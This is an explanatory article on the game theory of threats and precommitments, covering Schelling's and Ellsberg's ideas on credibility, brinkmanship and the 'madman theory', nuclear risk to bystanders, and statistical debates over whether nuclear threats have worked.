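# Threats and Precommitments When the Stakes Are Existential

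## What are threats and precommitments, and how do they change a bargain?

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the party making the threat. A precommitment is a step a party takes in advance to remove or penalise its own later options, so that it will act as announced. The two go together because a party whose threat is defied would usually rather not carry it out. A union that threatens a long strike has this problem, as does a government that threatens nuclear retaliation. Most of the tools for analysing this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

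Much of the vocabulary goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy from the 1950s on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he says that a party makes a threat when it says it will do something, if some contingency arises, that it would plainly prefer not to do at that point. A party gives a *warning* when it only points out what it would have reason to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser (usually called the target) has to ask why the landowner would act so much against his own interest.

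*Credibility* is the degree to which others expect a party to carry out its threat or promise. The party that makes a *promise*, like one that makes a threat, may later prefer not to carry it out, but the other side wants a promise kept. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. This right is useful because a firm that no court could hold to its word would find it hard to borrow money. Most threats also include a promise. A threat of massive destruction, for example, deters an enemy only if the enemy expects to escape destruction by complying.

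*Deterrence* means threatening someone to prevent an action, and *compellence* means threatening them to bring one about. The two differ mostly in who has to act. In Schelling's example, a driver who has parked across a road can stay there and leave the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job, because he must arrange things so that he will have to collide unless the other driver moves. For this reason, a party that wants to compel often starts the punishment at once and continues it until the other side gives way.

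### Binding oneself

In *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) calls the general problem a dynamic commitment problem. It arises when a party would gain today by committing to an act it will have no interest in performing tomorrow. His main example is NATO's doctrine of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French, among others, doubted that the United States would accept a nuclear war to defend France. Promises can lack credibility for the same reason. Slantchev argued that the United States could not credibly threaten air strikes on North Korea's nuclear plants, and that North Korea could not credibly promise to give up a programme that brought in concessions.

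Schelling argued that a party can sometimes solve the problem by giving up its own freedom. In the 1956 essay he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". This differs from the ordinary view that the richer, cleverer or better armed side has the advantage. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder would expect a calm and reasonable man not to go through with it.

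His example of a house sale shows the mechanism. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. He can now truthfully tell the seller this, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

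Schelling described several weaknesses in this tactic. The seller can look for the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. The bet is also useless unless the seller can see it, and if the seller has already sworn to take nothing under $19,000, the two men can't make a deal. Real commitments are even less clear-cut. Union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation may lose the power to accept less, which strengthens their hand, but neither they nor the employer can tell exactly how committed they are. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether somebody is using the tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident. His examples therefore show that self-binding can work, but are little evidence of how often it does.

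### One threat game, worked through

Suppose a threatener demands a concession. If the target concedes, the threatener gains 10 and the target loses 10. If the target refuses, the threatener can either carry out the threat, in which case the threatener loses 50 and the target loses 100, or back down, which leaves both at 0. Both sides know all these numbers.

The usual way to solve a game in which the parties take turns is *backward induction*. This means starting with the last decision, working out what the party making it would choose, and then moving back to the decision before, taking that choice as given. Here the threatener decides last. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −50 by carrying out the threat or 0 by backing down, so it backs down. The target can foresee this, so it expects −10 from conceding and 0 from refusing, and it refuses. When nobody can commit, the threat fails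 and both end at 0.

Game theorists need backward induction because the threat would succeed under a weaker test. Suppose a threatener plans to punish any refusal and its target plans to concede. Neither could do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium holds only because the target never refuses. Backward induction rules it out because a threatener that actually faced a refusal would drop its plan to punish.

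Now suppose the threatener first binds itself to carrying out the threat, where the target can see it. The threatener can no longer back down, so a refusal leads to −50 for the threatener and −100 for the target. The target would rather lose 10 than 100, so it concedes, and the threatener collects its 10 without having to carry out the threat. The threatener has gained by removing one of its own options. A penalty for backing down also works if it exceeds 50, because the threatener would then rather carry out the threat than incur the penalty. If the target concedes, the threatener never incurs it.

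If the target first visibly binds itself to refuse, a threatener that then binds itself faces certain refusal and a loss of 50. The threatener does better not to threaten, and both stay at 0. A precommitment not to give in to threats of some defined kind is called a *refusal policy*. It leaves the target no better off than if nobody could commit, but it protects the target from a threatener that could have bound itself. The policy has to come early because, as Schelling put it, disbelief or obstinacy helps before the other side has committed itself, but does no good once the messenger arrives with a threat that nobody can withdraw.

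The target also needs a heavier penalty than the threatener does to bind itself. Facing a binding threat, it loses 10 by conceding and 100 by refusing, so it will keep refusing only if conceding carries a penalty above 90. If the available penalties come to 70, only the threatener can bind itself. Schelling worked out a similar case, in which the player who cannot arrange a severe enough penalty for himself loses.

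In the remaining case, both sides bind themselves and neither sees the other do it. The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, leaving them with payoffs of −50 and −100, an outcome both would have given something up to avoid.

| Who is bound | What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener, visibly and first | The target concedes | +10 | −10 |
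| The target, visibly and first | The threatener leaves the matter alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both, unseen | The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −50 | −100 |

Schelling pictured the last row as bargaining by post, where an oath binds a party when it signs the letter, but the other side learns of the oath only when the letter arrives. Each side has reason to hold back for fear that the letters will cross. In this game, a threatener that binds itself without knowing whether the target is bound gains 10 if the target is free to concede and loses 50 if it is not, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a bound target is below one in six. Once the threatener has bound itself, a target that has secretly bound itself to refuse loses 100 instead of 10. The secret commitment could help the target only if the threatener suspected it beforehand.

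In the table, a party is either committed or not, which is too simple. A target unsure of the other side's intentions should concede once it puts the chance of punishment above 10 per cent, since refusing then costs more than 10 on average. A threat can be that credible without anything close to a firm commitment, because the threatener may simply be angry or have less to lose than the target supposed. Schelling doubted that parties can generally know each other's values well enough to rule this out. He asked how the Americans could know how badly the Russians would dislike a war that annihilated both, and how the Russians could convince them even if they wanted to.

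### Threats that move the point of disagreement

In the game above, the threatener asks for one particular thing. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already studied threats in a setting where the parties have a range of possible agreements. There, a threat changes the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if they failed to agree. Each party first chooses a threat, meaning the policy it will follow if there is no deal. Both then state demands. If the demands are compatible, the parties receive them. Otherwise, the threats take effect.

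Nash's solution to the bargaining stage is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When they are dividing a fixed sum of 100, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds to their combined payoff. With disagreement payoffs of 0 and 0, agreement adds 100 and the split is 50/50. Suppose instead that the parties' threats would leave the first at −10 and the second at −50 if they failed to agree. Agreement then adds 160, because it raises their total from −60 to 100. Half of 160 is 80, so the first party gets 70 and the second gets 30. The threats shift 20 from the second party to the first, even though neither party carries them out.

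The first party's share also equals 50 plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, here 50 + ½(−10 + 50) = 70. Because only the difference matters, a threat that would hurt both sides equally doesn't change the split, and one that would hurt the threatener more than the target reduces the threatener's share.

Nash's model and Schelling's differ on how much it matters whom a threat would hurt more. The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" as the mark of a plausible threat. Schelling objected that a party that can commit itself to a specific demand has no need of that comparison. The worked game supports his objection. If the losses from carrying out the threat were reversed, 100 for the threatener and 50 for the target, a target facing a bound threatener would still give up 10 to save 50. In Nash's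 division of 100, however, disagreement payoffs of −100 and −50 would leave the threatener with only 25. Schelling attributed the difference to the rules. Nash's parties can bind themselves to punish a failure to agree, but they stay free to accept any agreement. If one of them could bind itself to take 99 or nothing, it would do far better than 70. Schelling did allow that relative harm matters somewhat if the target might misjudge things and refuse, since the threatener then has to weigh its own losses too.

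Nash assumes that threats are binding, so a party that fails to reach agreement must do what it threatened. The 70/30 split depends on this assumption. Without it, the first party would do nothing if talks failed, because carrying out its threat would leave it with −10 instead of 0. The disagreement point would then return to 0 for both parties, and the split would return to 50/50. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend the reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can write contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. Their result helps most when the parties can expect a long future.

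### When the harm would be global

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of severe worldwide harm, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a large part of the world's population. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Every existential catastrophe is also a global one, but a war that killed one person in ten would be only a global catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. The arithmetic of threats stays the same when the numbers are larger, but some of the conditions that make ordinary threats manageable change.

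The game may not be repeated. Reputation is the most common way to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener, but it works only if the threatener expects later dealings. Schelling's example is the insurance company, which can threaten an expensive lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can because it has other accidents to settle later. In the worked game, a threatener that expected a reputation for firmness to bring it 60 in later dealings would rather lose 50 now than back down. If carrying out the threat ended all later dealings, the threatener would not gain that 60 and would have no reason to act. Schelling's other remedy, breaking a large threat into small ones and carrying out the first few as a lesson, works only where the harm can be divided. For cases where neither remedy is available, many nuclear strategists have turned to threats that raise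 the risk of disaster without making it certain.

When the stakes are existential, the parties have no experience of the worst outcome to guide them, and if that outcome were extinction, no one would survive to learn from it. Employers and unions have been through strikes, so they know roughly what a failed negotiation costs and adjust their demands accordingly. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out nuclear war, so leaders trying to judge how far an opponent will go have to rely on theory and on crises that ended short of disaster.

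Most of the people harmed when a threat is carried out have no part in the bargain. In the worked game, the threatener would lose 50 and the target 100. Suppose that everyone else would also lose 10,000. The target would still compare 10 with 100, and the threatener would still compare 50 with 0, so the outcome in every row of the table would be the same. The bystanders would gladly give up the 10 themselves to end the dispute, but most of them have no way to make the offer, and many have not been born.

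## How can anyone credibly threaten a disaster that would destroy them too?

A government that threatens all-out war against another nuclear power is threatening to destroy itself too. If the target refused, the government would rather back down than act, like the threatener in the earlier game that could not bind itself, and the target knows this. Threatening a bigger disaster doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the target more to fear but also gives the threatener more reason to back down.

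The economist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on this problem in 1959. The printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), lists four ways to make a threat plausible. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or seem irrational.

A government can make a threat more credible by arranging to lose something if it backs down, but this helps little when the stakes are existential, because it has nothing to lose that it values more than survival. An irrevocable commitment would work, but the government would have to hand the decision to something it could not stop, such as an automatic device. Most theorists have therefore looked for threats that make disaster possible but not certain, or for some advantage in seeming unreasonable.

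### How much risk is enough

In the earlier game, the target should concede once it puts the chance of punishment above 10 per cent, even if the threat is probably a bluff. Ellsberg called this kind of threshold the target's *critical risk*.

In the simplest case, the critical risk is the target's loss from conceding divided by its loss from the disaster. If the target would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000 in the disaster, the critical risk is 1 per cent. If it would lose 1,000,000 in the disaster, the critical risk is 0.001 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody can precisely measure a war and a diplomatic concession on the same scale.

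In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) applied the idea to two crises he had taken part in and later studied. In 1962, American threats helped get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. In 1965, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Soviet leaders could remove the missiles without endangering their regime, so a moderate risk was enough to persuade them. North Vietnam's leaders had a much higher critical risk and thought the United States much less likely to carry out its ultimate threats. Ellsberg thought the United States could do little to change either.

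The comparison also shows that a threatener can lower the critical risk by making concession less damaging to the target. President Kennedy privately told the Soviets that American missiles in Turkey would soon be gone, which gave them something in return for conceding. But Ellsberg knew how both crises had ended when he estimated the risks, and an analyst can always conclude afterwards that a target that held out had a high critical risk. To test the idea properly, someone would have to estimate both risks before knowing the outcome.

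The simple formula also assumes that conceding removes the danger. If conceding only reduces it, the target should weigh the concession against that reduction. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3 per cent if the target refuses and 2.5 per cent if it concedes. For a target that would lose 1,000 in the disaster, conceding reduces the expected loss by only 5, so it should not give up 10 to do so.

People also don't always weigh risks the way the formula requires. On a common account, leaders gamble when the certain outcome seems unacceptable and play safe when it seems tolerable, so a small change in how a leader values the status quo can shift the critical risk. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (Carlson and Dacey, 2008) finds that the size of the shift also depends on how good the leader's probability estimates are. This is a serious problem when the stakes are existential,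 because the critical risk might be one in 100,000, and no leader could tell that from one in a million.

### Leaving something to chance

A threatener still has to create the risk. Announcing that it *may* retaliate doesn't do this, because it admits that it still has a choice, and the target can guess what it will choose. Schelling proposed starting something that might end in disaster even if the threatener tried to prevent it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him. But if he starts to rock the boat, the companion has a reason to row, since the boat might tip over by accident.

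In a confrontation between nuclear powers, the accident could be a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions. Schelling thought this could happen without reckless leaders, because even in an orderly government, a quick decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. He used the point to explain how Western troops in Europe could deter a Soviet attack they might not be able to defeat. Any fighting would carry some chance of growing into a general war, and neither side could be sure of stopping it.

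Schelling based his account of *brinkmanship* on this idea. Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than a cliff edge where a person can look over and decide not to jump. Someone standing on the slope may slip despite trying not to, and if he does, he will drag down anyone roped to him.

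A small risk can also be a better threat than a certainty, because threats sometimes fail for reasons the threatener can't control. The message may not get through, or the target may have secretly committed itself already. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the threatener, each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and there is a 5 per cent chance the target will refuse whatever happens. If the threatener commits itself to certain disaster, its expected gain when the threat works is 9.5, but its expected loss from failure is 50. If it commits itself to a 2 per cent chance of disaster instead, the expected loss falls to 1. The threat still works on an ordinary target, because 2 per cent is above the target's critical risk of 1 per cent.

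Schelling concluded that the threatener should choose the smallest risk that will still make the target comply. He noted that this assumes a target will either comply at that risk or never comply. If targets give in at different levels of risk, a larger risk will make more of them comply, and the threatener has to weigh those extra successes against the greater chance of disaster.

The disaster may also happen before the target has a chance to comply. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to drive dangerously to make the threat believable, so they may crash before the hitchhiker has understood it. In the numerical case above, suppose the threatener has to run a 1 per cent risk of disaster to make its threat believable. Even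 against a target that always complies, it would have a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which is slightly worse than making no threat.

Such a threat works only if the target believes that the danger is real, that complying will end it, and that the threatener can't otherwise call it off. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner shows the enemy that only meeting the owner's demands will stop the box. Real governments usually have other ways out, such as recalling ships or troops. A target that sees one may wait for the threatener to lose its nerve, while both sides remain at risk.

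### A contest in risk-taking

Schelling called brinkmanship "a competition in risk-taking". The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models in which each side can give way or take another step that raises the chance of disaster. Each side has a limit, the greatest risk it would run to avoid giving way. This limit comes from the same ratio as the critical risk.

Suppose one state would lose 10 by giving way, another would lose 30, and each would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The first state will then accept at most a 1 per cent risk of disaster to avoid giving way, and the second at most 3 per cent. If both knew this, the first would give way immediately or never start the dispute, and neither would run any risk. A crisis develops only if they are unsure of each other's limits. The first state may raise the risk, hoping that the second's limit is below 1 per cent. If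 the second wrongly concludes that the first will accept more than 3 per cent, it may give way even though it is the more determined state.

Each side has a reason to exaggerate how much risk it will accept, so a state has to run some risk to be believed. Both sides also have to judge correctly how much risk each step adds. A government that thinks a naval manoeuvre adds a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, when it really adds 5 per cent, can take more risk than it meant to accept without knowing it.

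This simple contest leaves out the balance of military strength. Powell added it in a 2015 model, which *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) summarises. In the model, a challenger can use military force to take territory, and the defender can respond by creating a risk of nuclear war. Powell found that the more willing the defender is to raise this risk, the less force the challenger uses. If that is right, a defender that would lose an ordinary war can still limit the attack it faces, provided the challenger believes the defender would raise the risk.

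### Threats without any power to commit

Schelling's threatener starts a process that it can't fully control. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, ask what a threatener could gain if nobody could commit to anything. In their model, an aggressor can demand a continuous stream of payments from a victim, and a war would hurt both.

The aggressor gets nothing if its only weapon is all-out war. Suppose that after a war the aggressor would lose 50 a year from then on and the victim 100. If the aggressor went to war over a missed payment, it would take that loss and could never collect again, so the victim can safely refuse to pay. This holds even if the two may deal with each other indefinitely.

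The result changes if the aggressor can take a visible action that has, say, a 10 per cent chance of leading to war. Suppose it demands 20 a year and the victim stops paying. If the aggressor does nothing, the victim will conclude that it never will act, and the payments will end for good. If it takes the risky action, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 a year and a 90 per cent chance of receiving 20 a year again. On average that is worth 13 a year, so the aggressor will take the risk. The victim foresees this and keeps paying. A missed payment also saves the victim very little before the punishment comes. The aggressor can therefore raise its demand to almost 100 a year, the victim's loss from a war.

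The threat is credible because carrying it out protects the aggressor's income, and the aggressor will probably survive to collect it. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have ruined d'Eon too, and the king's government at first thought his demands ridiculous. After he published a few small extracts in a pamphlet, France let him stay in England and paid him an allowance. Schwarz and Sonin argue that a conventional air force may likewise be more useful than nuclear weapons for extracting concessions, because its owner can do a little harm at a time.

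All of this depends on what the victim concludes when it refuses to pay and goes unpunished. The model has another stable outcome in which both sides expect the victim never to pay, so the aggressor has no income to protect and no reason to take the risk. Other stable outcomes are worse. In one, the aggressor takes the risky action every five years because it would lose its credibility if it skipped a turn. If each action carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the aggressor would eventually start one. The model shows that brinkmanship can work without commitment, but it does not predict which of these outcomes will occur.

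A threat that only risks disaster becomes harder to use as the disaster grows. If the aggressor would lose 1,000,000 a year in a war and hoped to collect 20 a year from the threat, the risky action would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing war were below about one in 50,000. The aggressor would have to find an action with so small a risk, and the victim would have to recognize that the risk was not zero.

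Hwang is more doubtful that brinkmanship works. In Hwang's model, one party makes a series of offers and the other accepts or rejects each one. A weak party that accepts a bad offer reveals that it is weak and receives worse offers from then on. It is therefore reluctant to yield unless it is compensated for those future losses, and the other side finds it difficult to provide that compensation. This problem doesn't arise in Schwarz and Sonin's model, where the parties already know each other's payoffs, so a payment reveals nothing.

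Hwang's assumption seems closer to most real disputes, where governments worry a great deal about what a concession will reveal. But the "disaster" in that model is a rejected offer, which leaves both sides with nothing for one round and then lets them try again. When a refusal risks extinction, reputation matters only if the risk is small enough that the state will probably survive to face the next demand.

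### The advantage of seeming mad

The last of Ellsberg's four methods became known as the *madman theory*, a name that Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, attributed to Nixon. Ellsberg's list of his papers, *Decision Theory*, includes another 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness". According to a chronology from the American Mathematical Society, he repeated two of his lectures on coercion in Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard.

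The argument is that a sane leader will back down if the target refuses, but a mad one might not, and the target can't be sure which it is facing. If the target would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000,000 in a disaster, it should concede once it thinks the chance that the leader is mad enough to carry out the threat is more than one in 100,000, so the leader would hardly have to pretend to be mad.

By the same reasoning, a target would have to accept every demand from every nuclear power, because nobody can be that sure of any leader's sanity. Governments plainly don't do this. The mistake is to assume that the target will be safe once it concedes. A madman might attack anyway, or come back with a larger demand. For the threat to work, the target has to believe that the leader is mad enough to destroy both countries if it refuses, but sane enough to leave it alone if it complies. It will refuse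 if it doubts the leader's madness. If it doubts that complying will keep it safe, it has little reason to concede and may prefer to arm, look for allies or even strike first.

A leader also has to do something to earn the reputation. Hwang describes a model by Acharya and Grillo in which some nations really are bellicose and a rational nation may imitate them, which can lead to limited war. If two leaders tried this on each other, each would have to decide whether the other was pretending. Ellsberg allowed that a threatener might succeed by actually being irrational, and gave Hitler as an example. Real irrationality may make the threat more believable, but it removes the assurance that the threatener will stop when it gets what it asked for.

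### Losses that nobody counts

In all of these arguments, as in the earlier game, the parties ignore outsiders' losses. The table shows how large those losses can become. In each row, the target loses 10 by conceding, and the chance of disaster equals the critical risk. The figures are invented, on the assumption that larger disasters spread further beyond the two parties.

| Target's loss from disaster | Critical risk | Target's expected loss | Outsiders' loss from disaster | Outsiders' expected loss |
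|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |

The target's expected loss stays at 10 because the critical risk falls as its possible loss rises. Outsiders' expected loss can still rise, because their possible loss can grow by a larger factor than the target's. A war that began between two states could spread until it harmed everyone alive, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In the last row, the outsiders' expected loss is a thousand times the target's, in a dispute over something worth 10 to the target.

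A nuclear war could do great harm to countries that took no part in it. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Ellsberg about nuclear weapons, he believes that launching the American or Russian arsenal would kill almost everyone, largely through the famine that would follow. His view is at the severe end of expert opinion, but even much lower estimates include many deaths outside the warring countries.

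If only the target took these losses into account, it would become far easier to exploit. In the last row, a target that cared about outsiders as much as itself would concede at a risk of about one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000. A threatener that cared about outsiders as much as itself would not make the threat, because it would impose an expected loss of 10,000 on them to gain 10. Concern for outsiders therefore weakens the position of whichever party has it, and a threatener does best when only the target has it.

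Ellsberg asked in 1970 whether a president had the right to impose such risks. He thought the president and his advisers would have to justify overriding the public, Congress or allies if they did not agree that the risks were worth taking. People in neutral countries would have even less say, because they do not elect the president or belong to the alliance.

### Risks that add up

A risk that seems tolerable in one crisis becomes much larger over many. If each crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent over 50 crises (1 − 0.99^50) and about 63 per cent over 100.

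The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. A study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory covers four ways to assess how likely deterrence is to fail: historical cases, expert judgement, engineering-style risk analysis and the theory of complex systems. None gives the kind of frequency that insurers have for car accidents.

The sum also treats the crises as independent, each with the same known risk. If we think the true risk is the same in every crisis but equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster over 50 crises is about 33 per cent. After a frightening crisis, governments may also install better safeguards, or they may conclude that the danger was exaggerated and push harder next time.

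Schelling warned against concluding that the risk is low because a crisis ended without war. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game safe, and a government that gets its way without a war has little reason to lower its estimate of the risk. If the risk of disaster were 1 per cent per crisis, the world would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 crises without one. If it were 5 per cent, the chance would be only about 8 per cent. Fifty crises without disaster would therefore be fairly good evidence against a risk of 5 per cent, but very weak evidence against 1 per cent.

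The number of future crises and who takes part in them also matter. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes the absence of reckless nuclear blackmail in the Cold War to the caution of the two superpowers, and notes that nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Nine countries make 36 possible pairs of opponents, while two countries make only one. Most of those pairs have no serious quarrel, but the leaders of those that do may be less cautious than the superpowers were.

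## Have nuclear threats worked?

Two statistical studies of this question, published in the same issue of *International Organization*, seemed to disagree. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that states with nuclear weapons are no better than other states at winning concessions by threat. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) found that when two nuclear states face each other in a crisis, the one with more warheads is more likely to win.

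### Two ways of counting

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, gives a fuller version. It uses a list of 210 compellent threats between states from 1918 to 2001. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. The chapter counts a threat as successful only if the target gave in to every demand and the challenger used no military force.

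By this standard, nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. Nuclear challengers did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and each pair's history of conflict, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29 per cent with nuclear weapons and 41 per cent without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They also found no nuclear advantage when they counted warheads, accepted partial compliance or allowed some fighting. Nuclear challengers did not take noticeably more risks either. They mobilised or displayed their forces in 78 per cent of cases, against 74 per cent for the others.

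Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons for this. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city, but they can't do what challengers usually want, such as take over a disputed province intact or free hostages. A challenger's survival is also seldom at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept the consequences of a nuclear attack to get its way. Iran, for example, ignored American threats over the embassy hostages it held from 1979.

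Kroenig began with the contest in risk-taking described earlier and added the size of each side's arsenal. If a larger arsenal halved a state's loss in a disaster, the state would accept twice as much risk before giving way. Kroenig tested the idea on 20 crises between nuclear states from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) database. He counted each state facing each nuclear opponent as one observation, which gave 52 observations.

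Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that the superior and inferior sides won at similar rates if one counted crises instead of pairs of states. The two counts can differ because a crisis with several participants supplies several pairs. If one superpower prevails over three smaller nuclear states, the superior side has won one crisis but three pairings. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that a state's ability to keep its weapons safe from attack mattered more than how many it had. They advised against firm conclusions because the sample was small and the answer changed with the statistical model. An analysis of the crises between India and Pakistan since 2001, published on the website South Asian Voices, suggests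 that the link between superiority and victory may be weaker there.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as winning. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 per cent of the crises in the ICB database contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defends the database as one that scholars have long used and accepted.

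Both studies could be right, because they address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether nuclear weapons help a state that has made a demand get what it wants without fighting. Kroenig examines which of two nuclear states comes out of a crisis better, by whatever means. A larger arsenal might help a state hold its ground in a crisis without helping it force concessions from others.

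### The threats that leave no record

A government that decides not to invade because it fears retaliation starts no crisis, so neither study includes the threat that stopped it. Both studies also leave out targets that yield at the hint of a threat. Suppose a nuclear state wants concessions in 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the target yields before the state makes a formal threat. The targets in the other 50 are more stubborn, and only 10 yield when threatened. A researcher counting formal threats would record a success rate of 20 per cent, although the state got its way in 60 of the 100 disputes. Researchers call this distortion a *selection effect*.

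The distortion can also make threats look more effective than they are. If the same state had kept quiet in another 100 disputes because it expected a threat to fail, it would have got its way in only 60 out of 200. Nobody knows how many disputes of either kind there were.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for one form of this problem, in which nuclear states do badly because they make threats only when a great deal is at stake and the target is bound to resist. But only 51 per cent of nuclear states' threats concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. Nuclear states also failed on small matters, such as the release of the American ship *Pueblo*, which North Korea captured in 1968. A model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave much the same answer, though such a model has to make assumptions about disputes that nobody recorded.

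A reply on the political science site Good Authority, *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, counts opportunities for compellence instead of threats made. Nuclear states attempted compellence about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in every 16,000. Nuclear states succeeded roughly 14 times as often per opportunity, nearly all of it because they tried more often. This difference is hard to attribute to nuclear weapons, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had large forces and interests far from home, and would have made more demands than most countries even without nuclear weapons. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on the 2017 book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious states, and states in dangerous places, are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

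Most of the 49 threats by nuclear states were not nuclear threats. Six of the failures were South African demands that neighbouring countries stop helping the African National Congress. South Africa did not admit to having nuclear weapons until 1993, so the weapons are unlikely to have frightened its neighbours much. Leaving these six out raises the nuclear states' success rate only to about 23 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann include such cases to test the claim that merely having nuclear weapons gives a state leverage.

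*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counts only demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon. It finds ten since 1945, in nine cases, and judges three of them plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

Like the earlier version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) also explains why the balance of forces often fails to predict who will win. A state that knows it is weaker, or cares less, usually gives way early. The states still in a crisis when someone makes a nuclear threat are therefore fairly evenly matched, and the result depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. The balance should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, because the target could not take the balance into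 account beforehand.

| Study | Cases | Success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs of challenger and target, 1918–2001 | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without |
| Kroenig | 20 crises between nuclear states, in 52 observations | The state wins the crisis, by whatever means | The state with more warheads is more likely to win |
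| Downes and Glaser | Ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 | The target plausibly gave way to the threat | 30% |

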